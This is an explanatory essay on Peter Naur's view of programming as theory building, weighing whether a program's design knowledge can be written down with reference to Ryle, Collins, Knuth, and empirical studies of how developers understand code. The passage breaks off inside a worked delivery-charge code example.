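# Programming as theory building, and why code loses value without its authors

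## What did Peter Naur mean by calling a program a theory?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, and that the code is secondary to it. He called this understanding a theory. He concluded that a program loses an essential part of itself when the people who hold its theory disperse, even if all the code survives and still runs. The paper is the printed version of a keynote lecture he gave in Copenhagen in August 1984.

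Naur came to this view from practice. He trained as an astronomer, became the main author of the report that defined the programming language Algol 60, and wrote an Algol compiler for the Danish computer GIER, according to *Peter Naur a founding father of computer science*, a profile by DIKU, the University of Copenhagen's computer science department. (A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can carry out.) He was Denmark's first professor of computer science, and in 2005 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. *Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism* (Meyer, 2012) quotes a 2011 book of interviews in which Naur, by then over eighty, still described program development as building up an understanding rather than creating program text.

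### What programmers write

A program starts out as instructions that programmers write in a programming language. This text, called source code or program text, looks like a cross between algebra and very terse English. In a small program that handles loans at a town library, for example, one line might set the fine on a late book to the number of days late multiplied by a daily rate. A few thousand other lines would look up borrowers, work out due dates and print reminder letters. Programmers often leave notes among these lines for human readers, called comments or annotations, which the computer ignores.

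Documentation is whatever else people write about the program, such as manuals, design descriptions and specifications of what the program should do. Tests are small programs that run the main one on chosen cases and compare the result with the right answer. A test for the library program might return a 21-day loan after 30 days and check that the fine covers nine days. The codebase consists of the source code, tests, scripts and configuration files, usually along with a record of every past change.

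Somebody has to modify a library's program whenever the council abolishes fines for children or the library merges with its neighbor. Naur counted this work as part of programming. Barn and Clark (2011), in *Re-thinking Software Engineering Approaches*, warn against reading his title too narrowly, because by programming he meant the whole activity of design and implementation, and typing in code is a small part of that.

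In Naur's account, the expensive part of modifying a program is working out which change to make, because the programmer has to understand both the program and the new demand. He contrasted this account with what he took to be the common view, that programming is the production of a program and certain other texts. On that view, modifications should be cheap, because text on a computer is easy to edit. He thought nothing supported this expectation. Hardly anyone modifies a finished car or television set, and people who want a different building often find it cheaper to knock the old one down. Building in a lot of flexibility beforehand doesn't avoid the expense, because someone has to design, write, test and describe each flexible feature, and whether it proves worth the cost depends on future events.

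Naur also thought that employers should give programmers permanent positions and a standing like that of engineers and lawyers, whereas the text-production view treats programming like factory work, in which a manager can easily replace one worker with another. He also doubted the value of programming methods, meaning fixed sequences of steps that each end in a document. A theory in someone's head has no built-in parts or order, so he saw no reason to think that any one sequence of steps was the right way to build it.

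### Ryle's notion of a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who didn't limit it to scientific hypotheses. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) applied it to the result of any systematic inquiry, including a housewife's inquiry into whether a carpet will fit a floor. She spends the morning with a tape measure, pencil and paper. By the end she can lay the carpet the right way round and tell her husband why it goes that way.

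For Ryle, having a theory means being prepared "either to tell it or to apply it" when the occasion arises. He compared it to having a pen, which is different from writing with one. A person who has mastered Euclid can recite the theorems, but can also solve new problems with them, answer objections and work out the dimensions of a field. Ryle also distinguished having a theory from building it. A farmer who has made a path can stroll along it, but making it meant digging and hauling gravel. Similarly, the finished statement of a theory leaves out most of the work of building it, including the ideas its author tried and dropped.

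Naur's idea of a theory draws on Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. In *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, Miller illustrates it with a juggler, who could know every true statement about how high and at what angle to throw the balls and still drop them. Naur also repeats Ryle's argument against treating skill as obedience to rules. People can follow rules well or badly, and if following them well were a matter of having more rules, those would need rules in turn, and so on forever.

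In Naur's reading of Ryle, a person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it, answer questions and argue about it. This takes more than skill, since people can tell jokes or fish intelligently, and correct their own mistakes, without being able to say much about how they do it. To have a theory of a program, a programmer must be able both to change it safely and to explain its design and defend the changes.

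Naur added an example from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A student who knows that force equals mass times acceleration does not yet have Newton's mechanics. The student must also see that the law applies to both a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet, and be able to spot further cases. Naur held that nobody can state criteria for recognizing such similarities, just as nobody can for recognizing a face or the taste of a wine. He based his argument that documents cannot restore a lost theory on this claim. Ryle was more hopeful about teaching. He wrote that an intelligent person who receives lessons in a theory comes to have it, and he allowed that the lessons might be in writing.

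### The compiler and the monitoring system

Naur described two real cases from work on large programs. He had either experienced the events himself or heard about them from people with first-hand knowledge, and he didn't name the organizations, languages or machines.

In one case Naur described, a team he called group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Another team, group B, had to write a compiler for a modest extension of the same language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under their contract, group B received the full annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. During the design phase, group B sent group A its proposals for adding the new features. In several major instances, group B had not used facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length.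 It proposed patches instead, which would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the compiler's structure. Group A saw this instantly and could propose simple solutions that stayed within the existing design.

With that help, group B did get the compiler it wanted. But Naur found it significant that a highly motivated team with all the program text and documentation had still missed what group A saw at a glance. *Holding A Theory*, a later close reading of his essay, attributes the trouble to salience, meaning that group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts mattered for the task. This diagnosis is more modest than Naur's. If the problem was finding the important passages, better-organized documents might have prevented some of group B's mistakes.

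The compiler then passed to other programmers in group B's organization, who had no guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective. Naur took this as further proof that the text and documentation had failed to convey the most important design ideas. This seems weaker evidence than the episode of the proposals, because ten years of work under deadlines might spoil a design even if everyone on the team understood it, and Naur gave no details of what the later programmers knew or how they worked.

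The other case concerns a system that monitored industrial production in real time. The producer adapted each installation, which contained about 200,000 lines of code, to the customer's sensors and display devices. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. To find faults, they relied almost exclusively on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they could not think of any additional documentation that would help. Other groups of programmers were responsible for running particular installations. They had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, yet they regularly ran into difficulties because they had not properly understood the documentation. When they consulted the fault-finders, the fault-finders could easily clear the matter up.

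The case suggests that written material is much more useful to people who already have the theory. It doesn't suggest that program text is useless, since the fault-finders did use the code. But the comparison is loose, because the fault-finders had worked on the system full-time for years and Naur did not say how much experience the operating groups had. Ordinary experience could therefore explain much of the gap, though Naur could fairly have answered that people get a theory through this kind of experience.

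Naur concluded from the two cases that "at least with certain kinds of large programs", adapting and correcting them depends on knowledge that a group of programmers has through close and continuous work on them. This excludes short scripts that are run once and programs whose task never changes. Two anecdotes are also not enough to show how common the pattern is, or how group B would have done with another six months to study the documents. Naur complained in the same essay that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but nobody had tested his own view that way either. He did notice that useful data might have come from a 1982 Swedish dissertation, which recorded a large number of modifications to one commercial system with 500 programmers but did not mention that the result might depend on how long each of them had worked on it.

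### What the programmer knows beyond the documents

If the theory goes beyond the documents, it should be possible to say what the extra knowledge is about. Naur named three areas, and even the little library program has room for all of them. Suppose that the program treats borrowers according to the type of card they carry, and that the details sit in a table:

| Card type | Loans at once | Loan period | Fine per day |
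|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 | 21 days | 20 cents |
| Child | 10 | 21 days | 0 |
| School | 40 | 60 days | 0 |

A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program maps onto the world. Given any piece of the program text, she can say which part of the library's activity it corresponds to. For example, the school row is there because teachers collect books for a whole class. Given a library practice, she can also show where the program handles it or say that the program leaves it out. Any program leaves out nearly everything, and Naur pointed out that only someone who understands the wider situation can decide what is safe to ignore.

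The programmer can also justify the program's parts. A colleague might ask why the program exempts children through a zero in a table, when a rule about the borrower's age would also have worked. She could cite a principle of good design, or an estimate of how often the council changes its rates. But someone had to judge that this principle applied rather than another. Naur held that such justifications always depend in the end on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge, however much reasoning supports them.

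The remaining area is the ability to meet a new demand. To fit a change into a program well, the programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does, and that resemblance is between situations in the world. Say a care home asks to borrow a box of novels every two months. A programmer who sees that this is much like a teacher borrowing for a class can serve the home with the facilities that schools already use. One who misses the resemblance may write a new part of the program just for care homes, and it may work perfectly well. Group B proposed roughly this kind of addition to the compiler.

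### Two patches that behave alike

Naur observed that programmers can usually make a desired change in many ways, all of them correct if judged only by what the program does. Some of these fit the theory or extend it naturally, while others are inconsistent with it.

The library decides that its own staff should no longer pay fines. One programmer goes to the place in the code where the program works out a fine and adds an exception:

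```
if the borrower is on the staff list:
    fine = 0
otherwise:
    fine = days late × daily fine for the card type
```

Another programmer leaves that code alone and adds a fourth row to the table, "Staff", with 10 loans, 21 days and a fine of 0. She then moves the employees' cards to the new type. After either patch, staff pay no fines and everyone else pays the same as before. Both patches give the same results in every test of loans, due dates and fines, though the exception is arguably less work.

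Suppose the program's authors wanted every difference between borrowers kept in the table, so that the rest of the program never has to check who the borrower is. Only the new row fits that idea. When the library later gives its staff six weeks for each loan, the programmer who added the row changes one number. The programmer who wrote the exception has to write another in the code that calculates due dates. After some years of such exceptions, the table is still there, but nobody can tell from it what a given borrower will pay. The compiler that group B built from group A's work ended up in much the same condition.

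Suppose instead that the authors meant the table to match exactly the list of card types that the council sets by law and audits each year. Then the new row breaks the design, and the exception fits it because it is kept apart from the official categories. The table and the code around it could be identical in both cases. A comment beside the table would settle the question, if somebody had written one. Barn and Clark quote a related remark by the philosopher James Moor, who argued in 1978 that different ways of grouping a program's instructions can yield different theories. By "theory" Moor meant a set of true or false statements, which is narrower than Ryle's sense, but a reader who has only the code faces a similar difficulty.

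Naur also said that words such as "simple" and "well structured" make sense only in relation to a program's theory. Someone who uses them is comparing the program's text with other texts that would have produced the same behavior, and those exist only as possibilities in the programmer's understanding. He thought a program keeps its quality only if each modification is firmly based on the theory.

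### Program life, death and revival

A description of a program's condition should therefore include who is looking after it, and Naur introduced the terms program life, death and revival to describe this. A program is alive while a team that has its theory actively controls it, and above all controls every modification. It dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, but its death becomes visible when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

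A program can outlive its first authors if they pass the theory on. Naur thought that giving newcomers the program text and documentation was not enough. They have to work closely with people who already have the theory and see how those people deal with odd behavior and requests for changes. He compared this to learning to write or play an instrument, which pupils learn mostly by practicing under supervision. Even then, the theory may not be passed on intact, since team members differ in ability and background and each replacement may understand the program a little differently.

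Naur claimed that re-establishing a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", but added that the need will rarely arise, because a new team will nearly always include somebody with at least some knowledge of the old theory. Even with that help, reviving the program requires the new programmers to build a theory that fits a text they did not write, which he called difficult, frustrating and time-consuming work. They feel torn between loyalty to that text, including its obscurities, and the theory they are forming. Their theory will probably differ from the original, so it may no longer agree with the program text.

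Naur therefore advised discarding the text of a dead program in most cases and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. He thought this was more likely to produce a viable program and would take no more effort than revival, possibly less. He gave no figures, and later experience with rewriting is mixed. His advice assumes only that recovering the old theory would take a new team at least as much effort as building its own, not that revival is impossible.

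## Can a program's theory be written down?

Naur's claim that nobody could revive a program from its documentation alone would apply even to a very able team with unlimited time. He never laid out the argument for it in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
2. Nobody can state criteria that capture this resemblance.
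3. Documents convey only what their writers can state.
4. So re-establishing a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

Naur argued for the claims about resemblance but assumed the claim about documents, and his wording of it shifts. He first wrote that the knowledge "could not, in principle, be expressed in terms of rules", but later that the theory could not conceivably be expressed at all. The second claim is much stronger, because people can express things without giving rules, for example with a map, a recording of a tune or a worked problem in a textbook. Later writers have often taken up the stronger claim. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, a paper on software written with AI, describes Naur's theory as inexpressible in documentation.

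### Seeing that a new demand is like an old one

Many changes need little insight. If the council raises the daily fine from 20 to 25 cents, anyone who finds the number in the library program's table can change it. Naur's argument concerns harder cases, like the care home that wants to borrow books the way a school does.

In those cases, it seems right that the programmer has to notice a resemblance. But the resemblance is between situations in the world, so a librarian who has never looked at the code might notice at once that a care home borrows like a school. She wouldn't know that the program has a facility for schools, but she can learn that from the table. So the part of the knowledge that is hardest to state, a feel for what goes on in libraries, remains after the programmers leave. This would be much less true of a program whose subject only its authors understood.

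Naur supports the claim about criteria with a comparison to faces, tunes and the taste of wine. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had also used faces to illustrate his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on later work about the idea, points out that the remark is ambiguous. It might mean that we can't put all of our knowledge into words at any one time or, as Naur's argument requires, that we can never put some of it into words.

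The comparison with faces also works against him. Nobody can write a description that would let a stranger find one face among a million, but a photograph will often do it. Similarly, Kuhn's physics students may have no criteria for telling which situations are like a pendulum, but their textbook contains worked problems about pendulums, and they get better at seeing the likeness by working through them. Most of them have a teacher as well, so this doesn't show that the book would be enough. It does show that a document can get a resemblance across by example when nobody can define it. (Trained AI models also pick up resemblances that nobody has stated, though whether that gives them a theory is a separate question.)

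A program's text is full of such examples, since every existing feature shows how the authors fitted some demand into their design. *Holding A Theory* similarly argues against Naur that if a compiler has simple ways to add new features, its authors ought to be able to document those ways so that newcomers learn to find them.

### The regress of rules

Naur also relies on Ryle's regress of rules, an argument against the view that acting intelligently means first considering some truth or rule and then applying it. Suppose the programmer who put the new staff category into the library's table did so by consulting the rule "keep differences between borrowers in the table". She still had to choose this rule over others and see that it fitted the case. If that always required another rule, she could never begin.

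Philosophers still disagree about whether this works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts. Carl Ginet replied in 1975 that people can use their knowledge of facts without stopping to consider it. Someone leaving a room, for example, acts on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without putting the thought into words. If knowledge of facts can work automatically, the regress never starts. Ryle's defenders answer that even an automatic response can be more or less intelligent. A person can apply the right or wrong maxim to a situation without deliberately choosing it, and applying the right one seems to take know-how.

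Even if Ryle was right, it's not clear that Naur gets what he needs. Ryle borrowed from Lewis Carroll the case of a student who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a statement, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. The student accepts this too and still doesn't see it. More statements won't help him because he lacks the ability to reason, and a student who has that ability doesn't need them.

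Programmers who open an unfamiliar codebase are like the student who can reason, because they have written other programs and seen tables like the library's before. The regress shows that documents can't make a programmer out of someone with no relevant skill, but a skilled programmer might still use them to build a theory of one more program. To rule that out, Naur would have to show that the missing ability is peculiar to the one program and that people can only get it from those who already have it. His compiler case, in which group B misread the design until group A stepped in, is evidence that this can happen, but the regress provides no further evidence for it.

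A related worry is that know-how takes practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it. But a new team can practice on a dead program by running it, changing it and seeing what breaks. Naur's essay leaves it unclear whether this still counts as working "merely from the documentation".

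There is some evidence that practice of this sort helps. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, had AI coding agents rewrite functions (small named pieces of a program) from unfamiliar projects, compare the results with those of the original code, and write notes on what they had got wrong. With these notes, agents passed 32.1% of new tasks in the same projects, compared with 27.5% with notes drawn from reading the code and 19.1% for a standard agent with no notes. Practice therefore helped more than reading, though reading also helped, and neither method involved the projects' authors. The agents also found and wrote down conventions that had previously been unwritten, but they still failed most of the tasks.

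### What kind of tacit knowledge do programmers have?

The British sociologist Harry Collins found a case much like Naur's in physics. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser already working in American laboratories. No one succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who did succeed had learned some of what they needed through personal contact with people who had built one.

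The written instructions failed in this case, but better ones were possible, so we should be cautious about what it proves. The laser worked only if a wire called the top lead was short enough. Some of the early builders made it short because they were copying existing lasers, and had no idea that the length mattered. Once somebody understood that it did, a single sentence was enough to pass it on.

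In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says his early work did not distinguish between three kinds of tacit knowledge. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realize what the other person needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". People can easily make this knowledge explicit, at least a bit at a time.

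Somatic tacit knowledge has to do with the body, as in riding a bicycle. Polanyi gave a formula for how sharply a cyclist has to turn to correct a lean at a given speed. No human can ride by calculating this, but Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and depends on its social judgments. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but in Collins's view it can't judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable. He thinks this is the only kind of tacit knowledge that nobody can make explicit, as far as we can foresee.

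Apart from typing, programmers have little somatic knowledge that matters here. A lot of what they know looks relational, for example that the library's card types follow a council bylaw, or that the authors considered a rule about children's ages and dropped it because many birth dates were missing. *Holding A Theory* argues that group B in the compiler case had the information but couldn't tell which parts of it mattered, which is a good description of mismatched saliences. If that diagnosis is correct, Naur's main example of knowledge that documents can't convey involves the kind that is easiest to write down.

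This is hard to be sure of, because Collins warns that relational knowledge looks and feels like the other kinds until somebody makes it explicit. Until then, people can get it only through contact with someone who has it. The three kinds also usually occur together. So when group A's advice worked and the documentation did not, the knowledge may have been inexpressible, or nobody may have thought to put it on the first page. The result fits both explanations equally well.

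Programmers must have some collective knowledge too, such as a sense of what counts as a tidy design or of how much inconvenience library users will put up with. Much of this belongs to large communities of programmers and librarians, which outlast any one team. The knowledge a small team develops among its own members is a harder case. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a recent argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using collective tacit knowledge, which forms when small, closed groups of experts talk among themselves. A team that has spent ten years on one compiler might be such a group. Naur noticed that the Swedish dissertation on AXE, a system with 500 programmers, referred in passing to "a philosophy of AXE", and he took this as an indirect admission that the system had a theory behind it.

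If a team has collective knowledge in Collins's sense, then dispersing the team destroys that knowledge, and this would be the best case for Naur's view. But whether collective knowledge exists is controversial. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that a group knows anything as a group. On that view, a team that breaks up loses only what its members knew individually.

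### What running the code can and cannot preserve

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects instead that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is about. If an engineer builds a robot that rides a bicycle, she has made the task explicit, but a cyclist's knowledge is as tacit as before. This distinction matters for software because every working program mechanizes some task. The library's program may calculate fines correctly even though its maintainers don't know why children pay nothing.

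Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, is much more optimistic than Naur about what code can hold. He argues that code is the first medium for knowledge that people can read and a machine can check. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that books and journals can contain knowledge that nobody currently has in mind. One of his examples is a simplified program for a radiotherapy machine. It contains a number that somebody obtained by measuring that particular machine's output, and next to it a test that repeats the measurement. If the machine's output drifts, the test fails, even if everyone has forgotten where the number came from.

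Monperrus accepts, however, that a computer cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice, so he relies on someone explaining these in good prose. For example, the reason for the size of a safety margin has to go in a comment, and no test checks whether the comment is true.

### Writing programs for people to read

In *Literate Programming* (1984), the Stanford computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed that programmers treat a program as a work of literature, whose main purpose is to explain to people what the computer is supposed to do. In his system, WEB, the author writes a single file in which short sections of prose alternate with pieces of code, in whatever order is easiest for a human reader. One tool turns the file into a printed document, and another pulls out the code and arranges it for the computer.

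Knuth's worked example prints the first thousand prime numbers. The program tests whether a number is prime by dividing it by smaller primes, and the prose explains why primes up to the number's square root are enough. The program therefore sets aside room for only 30 of these divisors. Suppose a stranger wants ten thousand primes. If she changes the 1,000 to 10,000 but leaves the 30 alone, the program will go wrong, because it will need room for more than 60. But according to a note beside the 30, the square of the 30th prime has to exceed the last prime in the table. With that note, she can make the change correctly without speaking to Knuth.

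The example also shows how easily a careful writer leaves things out. Knuth mentions two ways to store the primes, as a list or as a table with a yes or no for every number. He chooses the list but doesn't say why at that point. The example is also a favorable one, because the facts about prime numbers never change and any reader can look them up. Knuth based his enthusiasm on his own experience and admitted that he couldn't be certain the method would suit everybody.

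In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) sides with Knuth against Naur and treats well-written prose as a good way to convey a program's theory. Burke built a system that keeps prose, code and tests in one file, for AI coding agents as well as people. He recommends that the prose explain motives and constraints, since a reader can get the rest from the code. He tried this on several small and medium-sized programs but left controlled experiments for later, so it's not yet known how well it works.

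Burke wrote a specification for a program that recalculates the date of an ancient Greek poem from astronomical clues, and an agent wrote most of the code from it. The agent followed the design closely, but it also carried over, without questioning it, an assumption about the direction of a mountain that Burke had not examined properly. Prose can convey an author's thinking quite faithfully and still leave the reader unable to tell which parts are sound.

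### Documenting a design as if it had been rational

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements began by admitting that nobody designs software in an orderly way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, and designers learn things halfway through that force them to backtrack. Parnas and Clements suggested that teams "fake it" by producing the documents that an orderly process would have produced. After each later change, the team would revise these documents as if the change had been part of the design from the beginning.

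Some of the documents they wanted are directly relevant to Naur's argument. One states what the program must do and lists the most likely changes. They called it insurance against the costs of staff turnover. Another divides the program into modules, or parts that one person or a small team can work on, and explains which design decisions belong to each, so that even an "ignorant maintainer" can find the modules that a change will affect. If the library's list of likely changes had included bulk borrowing by other institutions, a newcomer would have had a good chance of connecting the care home with the schools.

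They also argued that most documentation is of little use because writers put information wherever they happened to think of it, or in the order in which the program runs, and readers then can't find it. Group B may have had this problem, but Naur didn't describe how its documents were organized.

Even so, Parnas and Clements didn't rely on documents for everything, and recommended dividing the work into pieces small enough to throw away and start again if the programmer left. This is close to Naur's advice about dead programs, applied to one small part at a time.

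Many teams now keep records of design decisions as well. These are short notes that state what the team decided, what else it considered and why it rejected the alternatives. For the library, one might read:

> Card types match the categories in the council's lending bylaw. Adding others requires the council's approval. We considered exempting children by age but do not have everyone's date of birth.

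This would settle which of the two patches for staff fines fits the design. It took three sentences, and nothing in it seems hard to put into words.

Programmers can usually explain their reasons when a colleague asks, but they won't think to write them all down, because they can't foresee every question that later programmers will need to ask. This seems to me the most defensible part of Naur's position, and it explains why talking to an author is worth more than reading the same author's notes. The notes also need to come from people who still have the theory. *Reusing processes and documenting processes* describes a study in which expert programmers documented a program that someone else had written. They wrote more comments about instructions already explicit in the code than about the program's subject matter.

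### The strong claim and the weak claim

"Re-establishing the theory" could mean recovering exactly what the authors understood or building an understanding that serves the same purpose. Exact recovery may well be impossible, but it isn't necessary, since Naur accepted that even a living team's theory may change as its members are replaced. His impossibility claim also covers only wholly dead programs, which he expected to be rare.

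With this in mind, we can state two separate claims:

- **The strong claim:** no team, however skilled and patient, can use a program's text and documents alone to build an understanding good enough to explain the program, justify it and change it well.
- **The weak claim:** a skilled team can often build such an understanding, but it is slow and costly, and the team will make mistakes that the authors would have avoided.

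Naur's argument doesn't establish the strong claim, because people can learn from examples as well as rules, and new programmers bring skills of their own. A narrower version holds for particular unrecorded facts, such as which of two possible intentions lay behind the library's table. But the reason is almost the opposite of Naur's, since the authors could easily have written the fact down and didn't. The new team might still find the answer in the council's bylaws. If not, it could choose its own rule and apply it consistently, which would give it a usable theory that differs from the old one.

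The claims also require different evidence. One well-documented case of strangers reviving a large program from its text and documents would refute the strong claim. Failed attempts can't prove it, because a team that failed might have succeeded with better documents or another year. The weak claim is a matter of degree, so testing it means measuring how long new teams take and how much they get wrong, compared with people who could ask the authors.

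## What do programmers need to know that code does not tell them?

Nearly all programmers work on code that other people partly wrote, so they have to recover some of a program's theory even before its whole team has left. Researchers have recorded how much time this takes, what programmers want to know and how often they fail to find out. The results are more relevant to the weak claim than to the strong one, because most of the programmers in these studies could still ask a colleague.

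Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, summarize the usual account of how people understand code. A programmer working bottom-up figures out what individual lines do and combines them into larger units. A programmer working top-down guesses what the program does and looks for code that confirms or refutes the guess. Programmers switch between the two. Working top-down is more efficient, but the programmer needs some knowledge to base the guess on.

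### How long understanding takes

In *Measuring program comprehension* (2018), Xia, Bao and colleagues followed 78 professional developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies, for a total of 3,148 working hours. For two weeks, software on each developer's computer logged mouse and keyboard activity in every application. The researchers estimated from these logs that comprehension took about 58% of the developers' time. In an earlier draft, which covered one more developer, they estimated that editing code took only 5%. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones.

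The 58% includes time spent reading web tutorials on general techniques, such as how to connect to a database, and leaves out meetings, where developers may learn a good deal about their program, so it does not measure the time spent recovering a program's theory. The figure also depends on the method. Xia and colleagues compare it with the 70% that Minelli and others found for 18 developers over 700 hours, but that study covered only work inside the code editor, and three doctoral students supplied more than 85% of the data. In *Maintaining Mental Models*, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) asked developers at Microsoft to divide up their previous week. They counted understanding, designing, testing and communicating separately, and no single activity took most of the week.

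Xia and colleagues picked 200 sessions in which a developer had spent over 20 minutes on comprehension, and replayed the recordings to find out why. Comments were missing or inadequate in 46% of these sessions, documents were ambiguous or incomplete in 40%, and names in the code were meaningless in 38%. The researchers didn't attribute any session to unfamiliarity with the customer's business, yet five of the ten developers they interviewed named it as a cause. A screen recording probably can't show this kind of ignorance. Two interviewees who had led rebuilds of old systems estimated that developers on those projects spent more than 90% of their time on comprehension.

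### The questions that go unanswered

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, sat with 17 Microsoft developers at work and asked them to talk as if to a newcomer to the team. They noted each time a developer looked for information, and sorted the searches into 21 types. Venolia (2010), in *The Next IDE*, a set of slides, gives the share of searches that the developers put off or abandoned:

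| Question | Put off or abandoned | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| What code caused this program state? | 61% | 21 minutes |
| Why was the code implemented this way? | 44% | 21 minutes |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 41% | 49 minutes |
| What code could have caused this behavior? | 36% | 17 minutes |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 15% | 21 minutes |

The question about a program's state, meaning the values it holds at a given moment, went unanswered most often. It concerns the program's behavior, so someone with good enough tools could answer it from the code and a recording of the run. They could not use those tools to find the reasons behind the code if nobody wrote them down.

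The 44% comes from only 18 searches for the reason behind some code, shown in Venolia's chart. Developers found the answer in five, put off or gave up eight, and were still working on the other five when the observer left. By comparison, they checked what their colleagues were doing 43 times. Some of those who put off a search presumably got their answer the next day, when the right person was back in the office. Still, 15 of the 17 developers put off some decision because they lacked knowledge of the design.

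LaToza and colleagues got a similar result from surveys. They gave developers a list of 19 possible problems, and 66% agreed that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem, more than for any other item. Understanding someone else's code was a serious problem for 56%, but only 17% said the same of code they had written themselves a while ago. Naur would have predicted this gap, although people may also overestimate how well they understand their own work.

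In the same research, 82% of developers said it took a lot of effort to understand why code was implemented the way it was, and 73% said the same about finding out whether it was a temporary workaround. Programmers need to know this because they can safely delete a workaround once the original problem is gone, but a permanent rule may look exactly the same and have to stay.

LaToza and Myers (2010), in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, asked 179 Microsoft developers what hard questions they had recently had about code. The answers contained 371 questions, which the researchers sorted into 21 categories. The largest category, rationale, had 42 questions. Fourteen of these asked why the code was done this way, and fifteen asked why it wasn't done some other way. Another nine asked whether something was "intentional, accidental, or a hack". The program text usually contains no trace of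 alternatives that its authors considered and rejected.

LaToza and Myers warn that these numbers reflect what developers remembered, not how often each question comes up. They also found no dominant hard question. The Microsoft studies share several researchers and an employer, so they are not fully independent. Xia and colleagues' finding about missing comments gives some support from elsewhere, but they did not ask specifically about reasons.

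### Asking a colleague before reading a document

Developers at Microsoft usually began an investigation with the code. According to LaToza and colleagues, they spent 42% of their investigation time reading source code, 20% in a debugger (a tool for pausing a program and inspecting it) and 16% on the records of past changes. If that failed, they asked a teammate. They mostly avoided design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date.

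Ko and colleagues observed the same preference. In Venolia's tally, developers turned to coworkers 83 times out of 302, compared with 38 times for documentation and specifications together. Knowledge of the design was usually only in coworkers' minds. One developer described long meetings that ended in a consensus and added that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

Asking a colleague makes sense for the person with the question. Ko and colleagues saw developers struggle to put what they wanted to know into words, and a colleague can help with a half-formed question when a document can't. But asking also leaves the knowledge unwritten. LaToza and colleagues found that developers who had tracked down an answer very rarely recorded it, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Submitting a change to the code just to add a comment was a nuisance,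 and some developers felt they lacked the authority or feared that their name on the comment would make them the expert.

The evidence is mixed. In LaToza and colleagues' survey, developers said their teams kept about half of their internal design documents up to date, which the researchers could not reconcile with their much more negative interviews. Xia and colleagues saw developers add the missing comments themselves after 30 of the long sessions. Developers mostly had little to gain by writing down the reasons, since the benefit would go to somebody else, but nothing in these studies suggests that it was impossible.

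### Matching code to things in the world

Besides reasons, program text leaves out knowledge about the world that programmers need to understand it. In *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding*, Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster (1993) use the term "concept assignment problem" for the difficulty of discovering which human ideas a program deals with and which pieces of code stand for them. In their example, a line of code checks that a seat on a flight is available and then marks it as belonging to a customer. A person who understands the line can say that it reserves an airline seat, but that description draws on knowledge about airlines, passengers and tickets that is nowhere in the program.

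A tool can recognize some ideas from the structure of code alone. It can recognize sorting, for example, because sorting is a certain pattern of steps on data. It can't reliably recognize a seat reservation this way, because the computer only changes some numbers in a table, and very similar steps might book a hotel room or assign a locker. Biggerstaff and colleagues argue that no set of rules can infer with complete confidence that the steps reserve a seat. People work it out by guessing from names, comments and the way the programmers grouped things, and by gathering evidence until they feel sure enough.

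They illustrate this with code from a debugger. One group of stored values has names such as "brkpts" and "brkat". A stranger can see from the names and layout that the values belong together, but a reader who knows how debuggers work can infer much more. To pause a program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, a debugger typically saves the instruction at that point, replaces it with an interrupt and restores the original afterwards. So this reader expects to find a place where the debugger keeps the saved instructions and code that restores them, and she can look for both.

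The outside knowledge in this case is about debuggers in general, and she didn't need to get it from the program's authors. The argument therefore counts against the view that a program's text is enough, but doesn't support the strong claim. A new team that knows the field can supply much of what is missing from the text, though careless names will make this harder.

### A worked example

Suppose that a wholesaler of restaurant supplies uses this code to work out what customers pay for delivery:

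```
function delivery_charge(order):
    if order.total >= 150:
        return 0
    charge = 6.50 + 0.40 * order.weight
    if order.region == "N4":
        charge = charge + 12
    if order.customer == 2071:
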